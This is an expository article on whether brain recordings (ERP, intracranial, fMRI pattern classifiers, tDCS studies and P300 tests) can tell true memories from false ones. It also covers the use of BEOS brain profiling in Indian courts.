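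Even the main result rests on only about 16 false memories per person (24 lures, about two-thirds of them accepted), and the researchers then discarded trials with eye movements. They warn against reading too much into the lack of a difference in the mixed test, although a difference did appear in the blocked test with about the same number of trials. The blocked result is of little help for building a detector, because an examiner would have to know which items are false before putting them all into one block.

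### A trace of where the word appeared

Fabiani, Stadler and Wessels (2000) made the strongest early claim that an ERP can reveal a sensory trace. During study, each word appeared to the left or right of center, so the opposite hemisphere did more of the initial visual processing. At test, every word appeared in the center. Studied words that people recognized still produced lopsided brain activity that depended on the side where they had first appeared, but falsely recognized theme words did not.

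This design avoids several problems with ordinary old/new effects. The test word appears in the center and gives neither hemisphere an advantage, so the imbalance has to come from the earlier presentation. Familiarity, effort and confidence might change the overall size of a brain response, but it is hard to see why they would shift it toward whichever hemisphere first received the word. In a university release carried by Newswise (2000), Fabiani attributed the result to sensory reactivation. The team had set out to learn whether the brain stores information about events that people can't consciously access.

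The test presented the same printed word again, so the lopsided response could be a form of priming, as Slotnick and Schacter suspected of early visual activity in their shape experiment. The result therefore does not show that people consciously remembered seeing the word. A more serious limitation for a detector is that the experimenters controlled which side of the brain each studied word left a trace on. Witnesses usually look straight at whatever interests them, and nobody records which side of their gaze the rest of the scene was on.

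Later work suggests that side-specific activity plays a part in remembering and is more than a by-product. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* (Schreiner and Staudigl, 2020) describes an experiment in which Waldhauser and colleagues identified reactivation from a drop in certain brain rhythms on one side of the head. When they disrupted the back of the brain with magnetic pulses during retrieval, people became less accurate about the source of their memories. But this result concerns source accuracy in general and doesn't establish what a confident false memory would look like.

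### Recordings from inside the brain

Doctors place electrodes inside the skulls of some epilepsy patients to find where their seizures start, and many of these patients volunteer for memory experiments. The electrodes can record from deep structures such as the hippocampus. They also pick up fast, weak rhythms that are hard to measure through the skull. Schreiner and Staudigl note that the electrodes cover only part of the brain, and that the patients take medication and may have damage to the hippocampus.

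Sederberg and colleagues (2007), in *Gamma Oscillations Distinguish True From False Memories*, recorded from 52 such patients as they studied lists of words and recalled them aloud. Gamma activity, meaning rhythms between 28 and 100 cycles per second (Hz), was stronger just before correct words than just before incorrect ones in the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and the left temporal lobe. Stronger gamma activity in the same regions during study had also predicted which words patients would later remember. The timing suggested that retrieval began in the hippocampus and then spread.

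One advantage of free recall over recognition is that no test word appears on a screen, so the difference in brain activity can't come from processing a studied word for the second time. Free recall is also closer to what a witness does. However, most of its errors, called intrusions, are unlike critical lures. Some are words the patient did study, but in an earlier list.

Herz, Bukala and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories*, compared different kinds of intrusions to learn what the hippocampal signal tracks. In the half second before patients spoke, high-frequency activity (44–100 Hz) was lower for intrusions than for correct words, and about equally low whether the intruding word came from an earlier list or had never appeared in the experiment. Slower activity (6–18 Hz) dropped about as much for words from earlier lists as for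 correct words, but less for words that had never appeared in the experiment. In a second experiment, with lists built from categories such as flowers and insects, this drop was largest for intrusions that both came from an earlier list and fitted a current category.

The slower signal thus seems to reflect how well a recalled word matches the occasion the person is trying to remember. This limits its use for detecting false memories, because the errors that fit the occasion best look most like correct recalls. The high-frequency signal is the better candidate. It differed between correct and false recalls from about 650 milliseconds before the patient spoke until speech began, so the difference was not a reaction to hearing oneself say the wrong word. Its meaning is less certain, since high-frequency activity rises in many brain regions during many tasks, and some researchers regard it as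 a general sign that a region is active.

The differences in the recordings might reflect confidence, since the patients may have been less sure of their intrusions. Herz and colleagues tried to rule this out indirectly. People tend to become less confident as recall goes on, and intrusions tend to come late, so the researchers adjusted for each word's position in the sequence of responses. The differences remained, but position is only a rough measure of confidence, because a person can be much surer of one word than of another spoken equally late.

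Herz and colleagues then trained classifiers on recordings from the whole set of electrodes to identify individual recalls. With unrelated words, the AUROC was 0.55 for correct recalls, 0.53 for words from earlier lists and 0.54 for words never presented. With categorized lists, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. The classifiers failed to beat chance only for new words from a studied category, such as a flower that had not been on the list. These words were the experiment's closest equivalent to critical lures, although only 17 patients contributed to the comparison. Classification beat chance in about a fifth of patients for unrelated words and about a third for categorized ones.

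### From an average to a single memory

In *EEG decoders track memory dynamics*, Li, Pazdera and Kahana (2024) tested scalp recordings under conditions about as favorable as any laboratory could provide. Ninety-eight young adults each studied 576 lists of 24 words over 24 sessions, and the researchers analyzed data from 88 of these participants. They trained a separate classifier for each person on activity in the half second before a spoken response, then tested it on sessions not used in training. Because intrusions are more common late in recall, they also trained the classifiers on sets of responses matched for time.

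In scalp recordings, high-frequency activity was again stronger before correct words. The group-level difference was beyond reasonable doubt (*t* = 10 with matched responses), but the average AUROC for distinguishing correct recalls from intrusions was only 0.57, or 0.59 without matching. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.57 that wrongly flags 10% of true memories will catch about 15% of false ones.

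Averaging explains how an effect can be so certain and so weak at once. Suppose a detector scores single memories with an AUROC of $\text{AUROC}_1$, and a researcher instead averages its scores over $n$ independent memories of the same kind. Under the same assumption about normal curves, the averages have

$$\text{AUROC}_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.57, averages of ten memories reach 0.71 and averages of fifty reach 0.89. Nothing about any one memory has become clearer. The researcher has gained the extra accuracy by knowing in advance which fifty memories belong together, and in a laboratory that means knowing which are false.

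Averaging can also hide differences between trials. If accepted lures produce an average parietal effect 80% as large as that of studied words, each accepted lure might produce a slightly weaker response, or four in five might produce a full response while the fifth is a guess that produces none. The averaged wave would look the same in both cases. In the second case, a detector could catch the guesses but would miss the errors that produce a full response.

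Marte-Santana, Sánchez-Vincitore and Cubilla-Bonnetier, in *Electrophysiological Correlates and Predictive Power of ERP Components for False Memories*, tried to turn ERPs into a detector by fitting a statistical model to two ERP measures. They report 72% accuracy, but labeling every case "false" would have scored 67%, because two-thirds of the cases were false. The model correctly labeled 86% of the false cases but only 45% of the true ones. There were 297 cases, the number 33 people would yield if each contributed nine averages, one for every combination of three word types and three emotional tones, so the model seems to have classified averages, which is much easier than classifying single memories. The researchers describe no test on new participants, and they say the model is not specific enough for forensic use.

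The ERPs for true and false memories may have differed partly because there were fewer false memories to average. The 57 students who took the memory test accepted 56% of the studied words but only 11% of the lures related in meaning, or about 27 true memories and 5 false ones per student for each emotional tone. An average of five trials is much noisier than an average of 27, and noise makes the highest peak higher and the lowest trough lower. False memories had larger positive and negative peaks, which is what noise would produce if the researchers measured peaks, as their description suggests. The researchers also excluded 24 of the 57 students from the ERP analysis, nearly all because they had too few usable responses of some type, so the results describe people fairly prone to the illusion.

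Collecting enough trials is even harder with memories of events. Pérez-Mata and Diges review three experiments in which people saw an event, received misleading information about it and then took a memory test while their brain activity was recorded. Two of the three found smaller parietal responses to the misleading details than to accurate ones, and the third found no difference. One of the positive results came from Kiat and Belli, who staged several events so that they could ask about many separate details. The other two experiments got enough trials by asking about the same details repeatedly. Repeated questions can change a person's answer, and the later answers are not independent of the earlier ones. A witness to a single robbery has only one memory of the robber's face, and an examiner who asks about it fifty times may alter it.

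## Why do false memories look so much like true ones in the brain?

Brain scans and electrical recordings show mostly small and inconsistent differences between true and false memories, possibly because a false memory draws on associations the brain has stored. Someone who studies a list containing *snow*, *winter* and *ice* already knows that these words go with *cold*. If that knowledge brings *cold* to mind during the test, retrieval could work normally and still produce a word that was never on the list.

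Average activity is a poor test of this idea because a region can respond equally strongly to two words while representing them differently. Several researchers have therefore looked at the pattern of activity within a region.

### Comparing patterns of activity

Representational similarity analysis measures how alike two patterns are. Researchers record the activity that each word evokes in every voxel of a region, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. A high correlation suggests that the region represents the words in similar ways. Here is an invented example with four voxels:

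| Words | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average | Correlation with *cold* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cold* | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | |
| *snow, winter, ice, warm* | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.85 |
| *table, sit, legs, seat* | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.30 |

Every row has an average of 3, so comparing averages would show no difference. But the pattern for *cold* is much closer to the pattern for the winter words than to the one for the furniture words. Subtracting 0.30 from 0.85 removes the similarity that any two printed words would share and leaves 0.55, the extra overlap between *cold* and its own list. This extra overlap could still come from similar spelling or similar responses to the task, so researchers have to check for those separately.

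### Overlap in the temporal pole

Chadwick, Anjum and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic representations in the temporal pole predict false memories*, used this method to ask why some word lists produce the illusion more often than others. Eighteen people in a scanner saw the words from 40 four-word lists and the 40 critical lures, one word at a time, and judged whether each word had more to do with manmade or natural things. The researchers calculated the extra overlap between each lure and its list, then compared these 40 scores with published rates of false recognition for the same lists. They repeated the comparison for a small sphere of voxels around each point in the brain.

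Greater overlap was associated with more false recognition only in the left temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. Many researchers think this area combines information from the senses into general concepts. Differences in word frequency, spelling and the manmade-or-natural judgments did not explain the result.

The correlation across lists was 0.40, so overlap accounted for about 16% of the variation in false recognition. The researchers picked the 200 best voxels using data from 17 participants, measured overlap in the eighteenth, and repeated this for each participant, so that they never tested voxels on the same data used to choose them. On average, only about 26 of the 200 voxels lay in the temporal pole, so the 0.40 doesn't describe that area alone. The correlation is also well below the 0.87 that Deese found (for recall, with other lists) by asking people which words came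 to mind. A word-association survey would therefore be a better choice for someone who only wants to know which lists are likely to produce false memories.

The scans revealed individual differences that a survey of other people would miss. The same participants had taken a memory test on these lists between three weeks and eight months before the scans. Each person's overlap scores predicted their own confident false memories better than they predicted other people's, even after the researchers controlled for the published rates. The effect was small, with an average correlation below 0.15, but it suggests that people's errors partly follow their own associations.

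Overlap in the temporal pole also predicted how well people recognized the words they had studied. This supports the idea that true and false memories draw on the same knowledge, and it counts against using overlap to detect false memories. Participants weren't trying to remember anything in the scanner, so the overlap scores reflect what the words mean to them, not which words were on a list. If *cold* had been on the list, its overlap with *snow* and *winter* would presumably have been the same.

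Chadwick and colleagues can't say how overlap leads to a false memory. The list might activate the lure directly, or people might store the list's general theme, or gist, and later accept any word that fits it. Both accounts predict more errors when the words overlap more.

### Two traces of one event

The misleading association exists before a word-list experiment begins, whereas researchers supply it in misinformation experiments. In *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) scanned 57 students in Beijing as they saw an event, read a misleading account of it and took a memory test. This let the researchers look for traces of both the event and the misleading account in the same brain.

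The students saw eight events, such as a phone theft and a case of school bullying, each told in 50 photographs. Three hours later they read one sentence about each photograph, supposedly by another eyewitness. Twelve of the 50 sentences about each event contained a false detail. For example, a student might see a man put a blue candy box into a woman's bag, then read that the box was red. The next day the students answered questions about what they had seen in the photographs, choosing among the true detail, the false one and a new one (blue, red or white in this example). They chose the false detail 42% of the time and the new one 14%.

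For each question, Shao and colleagues compared the pattern in the hippocampus with the pattern recorded when the student saw the matching photograph, and with the pattern recorded when the student read the matching sentence. They counted a match as specific if it was stronger than the average match with the other 49 photographs or sentences from the same event. During the test, the hippocampus showed these specific matches:

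| Student's answer | Match with the photograph | Match with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| False detail from the sentence | Yes | Yes |
| True detail, after a false sentence | Not detected | Not detected |
| True detail, after an accurate sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong detail, after an accurate sentence | Not detected | Not detected |

In the hippocampus, false memories looked like correct memories that both sources had supported. Students who resisted the misinformation showed no more sign of a trace than students who got an ordinary question wrong. A detector that treated strong hippocampal matches as a sign of truth would therefore rate the false memories as more likely to be true than the correct memories of students who resisted the misinformation. Average hippocampal activity would not help either, because it did not differ between true and false memories.

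The match with the sentence best predicted a student's false memories. This match was stronger for false memories than for true ones, and it predicted each student's own errors better than other students' errors. The hippocampal match with the photograph did not predict true memories in this way. The match with the photograph did predict them in the parietal cortex, particularly the left angular gyrus, where it was also stronger for true memories than for false ones. True and false memories therefore differed in the cortex, although these cortical results came from an exploratory search of the whole brain.

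Psychologists have long disagreed about what misinformation does to the original memory. People may never have stored the original detail, or may have forgotten it before reading the false one. The false detail may overwrite the original. Or both may survive and compete during the memory test. Shao and colleagues favor this last account because the pattern for the original photograph reappeared while students read the false sentence, and both traces were present when students later gave the false answer.

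But the photograph and the sentence differ only in the color of the box. Both include a man, a candy box and a woman's bag, which the other 49 photographs mostly don't, so a student who never noticed the color could produce the same match. The analysis shows that the hippocampus distinguished this scene from others in the event, but not whether the student's brain retained any trace of *blue*. A cleaner test would compare a student's activity with patterns for the blue and red versions of the photograph, but each student saw only one of them.

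Shao and colleagues considered a related objection, that the questions simply made students picture the scenes again. They replied that this would happen for every kind of question, so it can't explain why the match with the sentence was stronger for false memories. The reply is fair about that difference, but it doesn't show that two competing details were present. The difference could also have a simpler cause. The scans covered the period when the answer options were on the screen, and students about to choose *red* may have paid more attention to that word, which they had also read in the sentence.

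### Stimulating the temporal lobe

The evidence from patterns is correlational. If knowledge stored at the front of the temporal lobe helps cause false memories, disturbing that area should change how often they occur. Patients with damage there tend to have fewer false memories in word-list experiments, but they also lose much of their knowledge of word meanings. Researchers have tried to disturb the area temporarily in healthy people, mostly with transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a current between two electrodes. The current is too weak to make neurons fire but may change how readily they fire. Researchers usually assume that the positive electrode (anode) makes the neurons beneath it more excitable and the negative one (cathode) makes them less so, though many experiments have found otherwise. A comparison group gets sham stimulation, in which the current stops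 after a minute or less.

| Experiment | Where and when | False recognition of lures | Recognition of studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boggio, Fregni and colleagues (2009) | Left, or left and right, during study and test | Lower | No change |
| Díez, Gómez-Ariza and colleagues (2017) | Left, during study | Lower for one type of list, with the anode | No change |
| Friehs, Greene and Pastötter (2021) | Left, during test | Higher with the cathode than with the anode | Worse with either |
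| Alonso, Díez-Álamo and colleagues (2021) | Right, during study | No change | No change |

The experiment with the largest effects was also the smallest. In *Temporal Lobe Cortical Electrical Stimulation during the Encoding and Retrieval Phase*, Boggio and colleagues divided 30 students into three groups. Compared with sham stimulation, false memories were 46% less common when the current acted mainly on the left side and 73% less common when it acted on both sides. The students studied only three lists. The researchers also stimulated no other part of the brain for comparison, so the effect might not be specific to the temporal lobe.

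Boggio and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which magnetic pulses over the left temporal lobe reduced false memories by 36%. These pulses are supposed to make neurons less excitable, and the anode more excitable. They suggest that the current activates a wide area, which then competes with the circuits that process meaning. They call this explanation speculative, and the explanation makes the theory hard to refute because either more or less excitability can be taken as support.

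In *The processing of semantic relatedness in the brain*, Díez and colleagues ran a more careful test with 65 students and 16 lists per person. Half the lists contained varied associates of the lure, such as *rotten*, *worm*, *tree* and *Eden* for *apple*. The other half contained members of the same category, such as *pear*, *banana* and *peach*. Students accepted 46% of the lures for associative lists when the anode was over the left temporal lobe, compared with 67% under sham stimulation. For category lists, the rates were about the same (58% and 59%).

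This fits the idea that the area links loosely related words into one concept. Under sham stimulation, lists with more two-way associations between the lure and the other words produced more false memories. This relationship was no longer reliable under anodal stimulation. However, a standard analysis that separates the ability to distinguish words from the willingness to say "old" found a reliable change only in willingness. General caution doesn't fully explain the result, because students accepted 16% of the lures from unstudied associative lists with or without the current. The experiment may have been too small to separate the two explanations.

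The null result comes from *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Right Anterior Temporal Lobe*, in which Alonso and colleagues used the same lists and nearly the same procedure on the other side of the head. Students accepted 53% of the associative lures under both anodal and sham stimulation. A Bayesian analysis found the data about four times as likely if stimulation had no effect on false recognition than if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect. The researchers favor the explanation that the left temporal lobe is more involved in processing words. If so, the null result strengthens the case for the left side, because it shows that the reduction in false memories depends on where the electrodes go. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that the same current might instead be less effective on the right.

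Some of the apparent reduction in false memories in the earlier, left-side experiment may reflect an unusually high rate in its sham group. Students given sham stimulation accepted 67% of the associative lures in that experiment but only 53% in the later, right-side one. Students given anodal current on the left accepted 46%, only seven points below the sham group in the later experiment.

Friehs and colleagues, in *Transcranial direct current stimulation over the left anterior temporal lobe*, stimulated 78 people during the test instead. Stimulation made people worse at recognizing words they had studied, whichever electrode was over the temporal lobe. This fits Chadwick and colleagues' finding that true memories also rely on the temporal lobe's knowledge of meaning. But in the experiments that stimulated people during study, false memories decreased and true ones were unaffected, which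 is harder to explain if both rely on the same knowledge. People may still have recognized the words they really heard by remembering other details, such as the sound, which they would not have for a lure.

Results for the parietal cortex are mixed too. In *Anodal tDCS of the left inferior parietal cortex enhances memory* (2024), Haciahmet, Friehs and colleagues found that stimulation during a test improved memory for correct details without affecting memory for misinformation. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that the left angular gyrus, part of that area, held information about the original photographs. But Pérez-Mata and Diges describe two word-list experiments in which parietal stimulation increased false recognition. Together, the stimulation studies make it plausible that the left temporal lobe helps cause the word-list illusion, but they are too few, too small and too inconsistent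 to show how.

### Does retrieval really run normally?

There is fairly good evidence that false memories use real stored information. That information is general knowledge in word-list experiments and a memory of something the person read in misinformation experiments. The student who remembers a red candy box did come across a red box, but misremembers where. Language models may make a comparable error in associated hallucinations, where a strong learned association with the subject of a question leads to a false answer.

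Whether retrieval works normally is less clear. Remembering includes checking what comes to mind, and people accept a false memory only if that check fails. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (2026) attributes word-list errors both to activation that spreads from studied words to lures and to poor monitoring during the test. Shao and colleagues found a possible sign of such monitoring. When students gave a false answer, the left lateral prefrontal cortex was more active if the hippocampal pattern matched the sentence more closely and the photograph less closely. If this activity reflects checking, the students checked and still got the answer wrong. Even a late warning improves accuracy, so people can avoid at least some of these errors at the test. Perhaps the search for a memory works normally but the check on its source does not.

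The two kinds of error may also have less in common than this description implies. *Multimodal prior knowledge determines false memory formation* (2025) notes that people prone to the word-list illusion are not consistently prone to the misinformation effect. The correlations are weak or vary from study to study. This could mean that the mechanisms differ. But misinformation experiments usually test few details per person, which makes each person's score unreliable, and unreliable scores would hide a real relationship.

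Neither kind of experiment covers memories of entire events that never happened, which are the false memories that matter most in some criminal cases. Researchers have produced such memories by questioning people over several weeks about a made-up childhood incident, such as getting lost in a shopping center. About 15% of adults come to remember the incident in detail, and more than 35% do if they are also asked to imagine it. Pérez-Mata and Diges point out that stored gist does not easily explain these cases, since there was no event to leave a gist. General knowledge of shopping centers and of being lost might supply the material, which would fit with people's tendency to reject suggested events that are too strange to match anything they know. But Pérez-Mata and Diges knew of no study that had measured brain activity during an implanted memory, so nobody knows whether it would look like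 a true one.

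## Can a brain scan show whether one particular memory is true?

A judge usually needs to know whether one particular memory is true, but most brain studies test whether true and false memories differ on average. With fMRI, as with scalp recordings, an average difference may not show whether a single memory is true.

Suppose a brain region responds slightly more strongly to true memories than to false ones. Its responses to each kind follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the two means lie 0.3 standard deviations apart. The AUROC for single memories is then

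$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.58$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The two distributions overlap by 88%. If true and false memories are equally common, even the best cutoff, halfway between the means, puts only 56% of them in the right group.

Now suppose a researcher records a thousand trials of each kind. The two distributions overlap as much as before, but the standard error of the difference between the means is only $\sqrt{2/1000}$, or about 0.045 standard deviations. The expected difference is nearly seven times that, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a billion experiments.

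Pattern classifiers may get around this by combining many voxels recorded at the same moment. If 25 voxels each showed the 0.3 difference and their noise were independent, their sum would differ by 1.5 standard deviations and the AUROC would rise to 0.86. But real voxels share much of their noise. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the same 25 voxels would reach only 0.72, and no number of such voxels would get past 0.75. A classifier can do better when some voxels are more informative than others, because it gives each voxel its own weight, but experiments are needed to measure how much better.

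### Faces in the scanner

In *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states* (2010), Rissman, Greely and Wagner tested this with faces. Sixteen young adults studied 210 photographs of faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, they lay in a scanner and saw 400 faces one at a time, 200 studied and 200 new. For each face, they chose one of five answers: they recollected studying it, they thought they had studied it (confident or unsure), or they thought it was new (confident or unsure). They correctly identified 70% of the studied faces and 71% of the new ones.

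For each face, the researchers averaged the activity in 23,000 voxels from four to eight seconds after it appeared, when the blood-oxygen response peaks. They left out the regions that control movement so that the classifier could not succeed by detecting which button the person had pressed. They trained the classifier on nine-tenths of a person's trials and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested it on every trial.

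| Faces compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Studied faces called old, against new faces called new | 0.83 |
| Studied faces only: called old, against called new | 0.75 |
| New faces only: called old, against called new | 0.70 |
| Faces called old but unsure: studied, against new | 0.59 |
| Faces called new but unsure: studied, against new | 0.51 |

The 0.83 is hard to interpret alone because what people believed matched what had happened in that comparison. The other comparisons varied one while holding the other constant, and they show that the scans revealed what people believed much better than what they had seen. Among faces that were all studied, or all new, the classifier separated "old" answers from "new" answers fairly well. Among faces that people had judged in the same way, it barely separated the studied ones from the new ones.

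Both figures are AUROCs in the original paper, but later accounts present them as accuracies. *Evidence of memory from brain data* gives the 0.83 as 83% accuracy, and Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, write that the classifier distinguished true from false recognition "only 59% of the time". The accuracy corresponding to the 0.83 was 76%, and it rose to as much as 95% when the researchers counted only the trials on which the classifier's output was most decisive. An AUROC of 0.59 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56% if the scores follow normal curves like those above.

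The 0.59 also covers only answers that people marked as unsure. On average, each participant claimed to recollect about two of the new faces and was confident of having seen another eleven, too few to train a classifier, so the study did not test the confident false memories that matter most in court. Even for unsure answers, only 13 of the 16 participants had enough trials.

People's own ratings were a useful guide to whether their memories were true in this experiment. Participants were right about 94% of the faces they said they recollected, 80% of those they were confident they had seen but did not recollect, and 56% of those they thought they had seen but were unsure about. Pooled over participants, these ratings alone separate true from false recognition with an AUROC of about 0.69. The classifier's AUROC was 0.59 among answers with identical ratings, so the scan appears to add a little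 information to the ratings.

Rissman and colleagues were not convinced that the classifier had detected what actually happened. "Unsure" can mean anything from a fair hunch to a pure guess, and people may have felt slightly surer about faces they really had studied. A classifier that detected what had happened should also have worked for faces that people called new, but there it performed at chance. When the researchers trained the classifier on other people's scans, its result for unsure recognition no longer reliably beat chance, whereas the classifiers for belief transferred well from person to person.

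The researchers also found a faint hint of a sensory trace when they ran the classifier on one small sphere of voxels at a time. One of the two best places for separating true from false recognition was in the right fusiform and inferior temporal cortex, which helps to process faces. The sensory reactivation hypothesis predicts a difference in this sort of region. But the AUROC there was only 0.57, and picking the best of thousands of overlapping spheres tends to inflate that figure.

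A second experiment tested whether a studied face leaves a detectable trace when people aren't asked whether they remember it. Seven people saw studied and new faces in the scanner and judged only whether each was male or female. On average, parts of the visual cortex and the medial temporal lobe responded less to the studied faces, which is a typical sign of priming. But the AUROC for single faces was only 0.56, which was not reliably above chance in so small a group. It was 0.71 in later trials, when the same people had to say whether they recognized each face. The 0.56 result is discouraging for efforts to expose false memories through an unconscious trace.

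### What such a detector would be worth

Suppose someone recognizes 100 items, and 20 of these memories are false. Suppose also, generously, that a classifier flags 59% of the false memories and passes 59% of the true ones. It will flag about 12 false memories and 33 true ones, so about 26% of the flagged memories are false. Before the scan, each memory had an estimated 20% chance of being false. Among the memories that the classifier passes, about 15% are false.

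An investigator who discarded every flagged memory would lose 33 true ones to get rid of 12 false ones. A stricter cutoff would discard fewer true memories but also catch fewer false ones. A flag from this detector could hardly justify disbelieving a witness, though it might justify checking a memory when that is easy to do.

### Memories of real events

Richer memories might be easier to classify than an hour-old memory of a stranger's photograph. Rissman, Chow and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding fMRI Signatures of Real-world Autobiographical Memory Retrieval*, had 16 Stanford students wear a small camera around their necks for three weeks. The camera took pictures automatically and had no screen, so the students never saw the pictures. About a week later, in a scanner, they viewed 300 sequences of four photographs, 180 from their own camera and 120 from other participants' cameras. For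 each sequence, the students rated how well they remembered the event or how sure they were that it was not theirs.

The classifier distinguished between events from the students' own lives that they recognized and events from other people's lives that they correctly rejected, with an AUROC of 0.92, which the later reviews give as 91% accuracy. On the 10% of trials where its output was most decisive, the AUROC was 0.99. Performance did not fall significantly for events from the first week of wearing the camera. A classifier trained on the earlier face experiment still reached 0.75 on these events, so recognizing a face and recognizing an event seem to share much of the same brain activity.

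None of this shows that the classifier can detect false memories. The students were right about 80% of the sequences, unsure about 13% and wrong about only 7%. On average, each student mistook other people's events for their own in fewer than 16 sequences, so the researchers analyzed only correct answers. In every trial they analyzed, the student's belief matched the truth, as in the comparison of correctly judged faces that gave 0.83. If a student had mistaken someone else's picnic for their own, the face experiment suggests that the scan would have looked much like one of a real memory.

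Pictures from a student's own camera also showed familiar friends and rooms, while the others mostly showed unfamiliar ones, a difference that had little to do with remembering an event. Some visual areas were more active for other people's events, and the researchers thought this was probably because the people and places were new. They reduced this problem by excluding events that students merely knew were theirs, for instance because they spotted their own bicycle, but a general sense of familiarity could still have contributed to the result.

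A follow-up study was more relevant to false memories because it separated living through an event from seeing pictures of it. According to Rissman and Murphy, Chow and colleagues showed participants some of the photographs, both from their own lives and from someone else's, the day before the scan. Activity in one network of regions, including the medial temporal lobe and the left angular gyrus, better predicted whether an event came from the person's own life. Activity in another network, mostly in the left frontal and parietal lobes, better predicted whether the person had previewed the photographs.

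This is encouraging because the misinformation effect comes from confusing firsthand and secondhand knowledge. But previewing a photograph of a stranger's party does not make people believe they were there. Participants could usually tell their own experiences from the previewed photographs, and the networks may have reflected that judgment. It would be more useful to test people who had come to believe they were at the party.

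The results of a mock-crime experiment were less hopeful. In this 2015 study, which Rissman and Murphy also review, Peth and colleagues had one group plan and carry out a theft of money and a compact disc, a second group only plan it, and a third group learn some of the details in an innocent context. Patterns of brain activity showed whether a person knew about the crime but did not reliably show which group the person belonged to. In another experiment, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance when participants tried to conceal which faces they recognized.

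### What the P300 test detects

Researchers were using scalp electrodes to test people's knowledge of crimes long before anyone tried pattern classifiers. They usually measure the P300, a positive voltage over the parietal lobe that appears between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something rare and meaningful. People typically produce one when they hear their own name in a list of strangers' names.

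Suppose the police want to know whether a suspect recognizes a stolen ring. The examiner shows three kinds of item:

- the *probe*, which is the ring and appears rarely
- *irrelevant* items of the same kind, such as a watch, a necklace and a bracelet, which make up most of the test
- a *target*, also rare, for which everyone has to press a special button

The target should produce a P300 in anybody, so seeing one confirms that the recording works. The ring should produce one only in people to whom it means something. The examiner presents the items several hundred times and averages the responses to each kind of item. A computer then repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded trials and counts how often the average response to the ring exceeds the average response to the irrelevant items. If this happens in, say, at least 90% of the samples, the examiner concludes that the suspect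 recognizes the ring.

Studies of this test often report that it classified more than 85% of people correctly, and sometimes all of them. It has also worked on memories of everyday life. Meixner and Rosenfeld had 24 people wear a video camera for a few hours and tested them the next day. Twelve saw words for places they had been, such as *grocery store*, and the other 12 saw only irrelevant words. The test separated the two groups perfectly.

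These results are much better than anything researchers have achieved with single trials. Rissman and Murphy cite a 2018 experiment in which a classifier for scalp recordings reached only 56% to 61% accuracy on single memory trials. The P300 test avoids this weakness by showing the same ring many times. The examiner can average the responses without knowing whether the suspect is guilty, because they are all responses to the ring. The average shows more clearly whether the ring means something to the suspect.

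A P300 test can indicate that a detail is meaningful to someone, which is different from showing that their memory is true. In one mock-crime experiment, some participants were told to steal a ring but didn't. The test could hardly distinguish them from the participants who had stolen it, because both groups knew about the ring. A false memory should cause the same problem. If a witness wrongly believes that the robber carried a knife, the word *knife* is meaningful to that witness and will probably produce a P300. The test might help to show that the witness is sincere, but few people doubt the sincerity of someone with a false memory.

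The choice of comparison items can also mislead the examiner. A baseball bat shown with a tire iron, a candlestick and a brick stands out as the only piece of sports equipment, and it might produce a P300 in an innocent person who played baseball as a child. A jewel thief who never touched the ring might respond to the "irrelevant" necklace because of another burglary.

A missing P300 is also hard to interpret, because people don't remember everything they encounter. A burglar who sweeps jewelry into a bag in the dark may never form a memory of a particular ring. Someone with a genuine alibi may not recognize photographs of the place where they were if they paid little attention to it.

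A more basic obstacle to using the test on false memories is that the examiner has to know, or at least suspect, which item is true to choose the probe. If investigators already knew that the robber had carried a gun, they would not need the test to tell them that the witness was wrong about the knife.

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), written for American judges, describes a newer proposal based on the N400, a brain response that depends on how well things fit together. An examiner could pair *body* with *lake* and then with *basement*, and see which pairing seems to surprise the suspect less. This might reveal where the suspect thinks the body is, but good fit is weak evidence of truth, as critical lures show.

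### Brain evidence in court

In 2008, an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, Udit Bharati, relying partly on Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature profiling (BEOS). *Evidence of memory from brain data* recounts how Sharma sat alone in a cap of electrodes and listened in silence to statements based on the investigators' version of events, such as "I got arsenic from the shop". A computer purportedly detected "experiential knowledge" of the murder in her brain activity. Within six months, the laboratory that tested her had provided evidence in the murder convictions of two more people.

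BEOS's developers say that it detects traces of having lived through an event, rather than just knowing about it. If it did, it would solve the problem that made the mock-crime experiments fail. But its methods haven't gone through rigorous peer review, and outside researchers don't know enough about them to check the claim. A suspect has also usually heard the accusation many times before the test, so even an innocent suspect knows a lot about the alleged crime.

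According to Rissman and Murphy, a higher court soon overturned the ruling against Sharma. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India held that investigators may not force anyone to take a brain-based test of this kind, a polygraph test or an interview under a "truth drug". It added that the results of a voluntary test are not admissible as evidence in themselves, although material that investigators discover with their help may be. Indian investigators have used BEOS in hundreds of cases and apparently still use it as an investigative tool. Singapore has also licensed it. Requiring consent protects people's rights but does not make the test more accurate.

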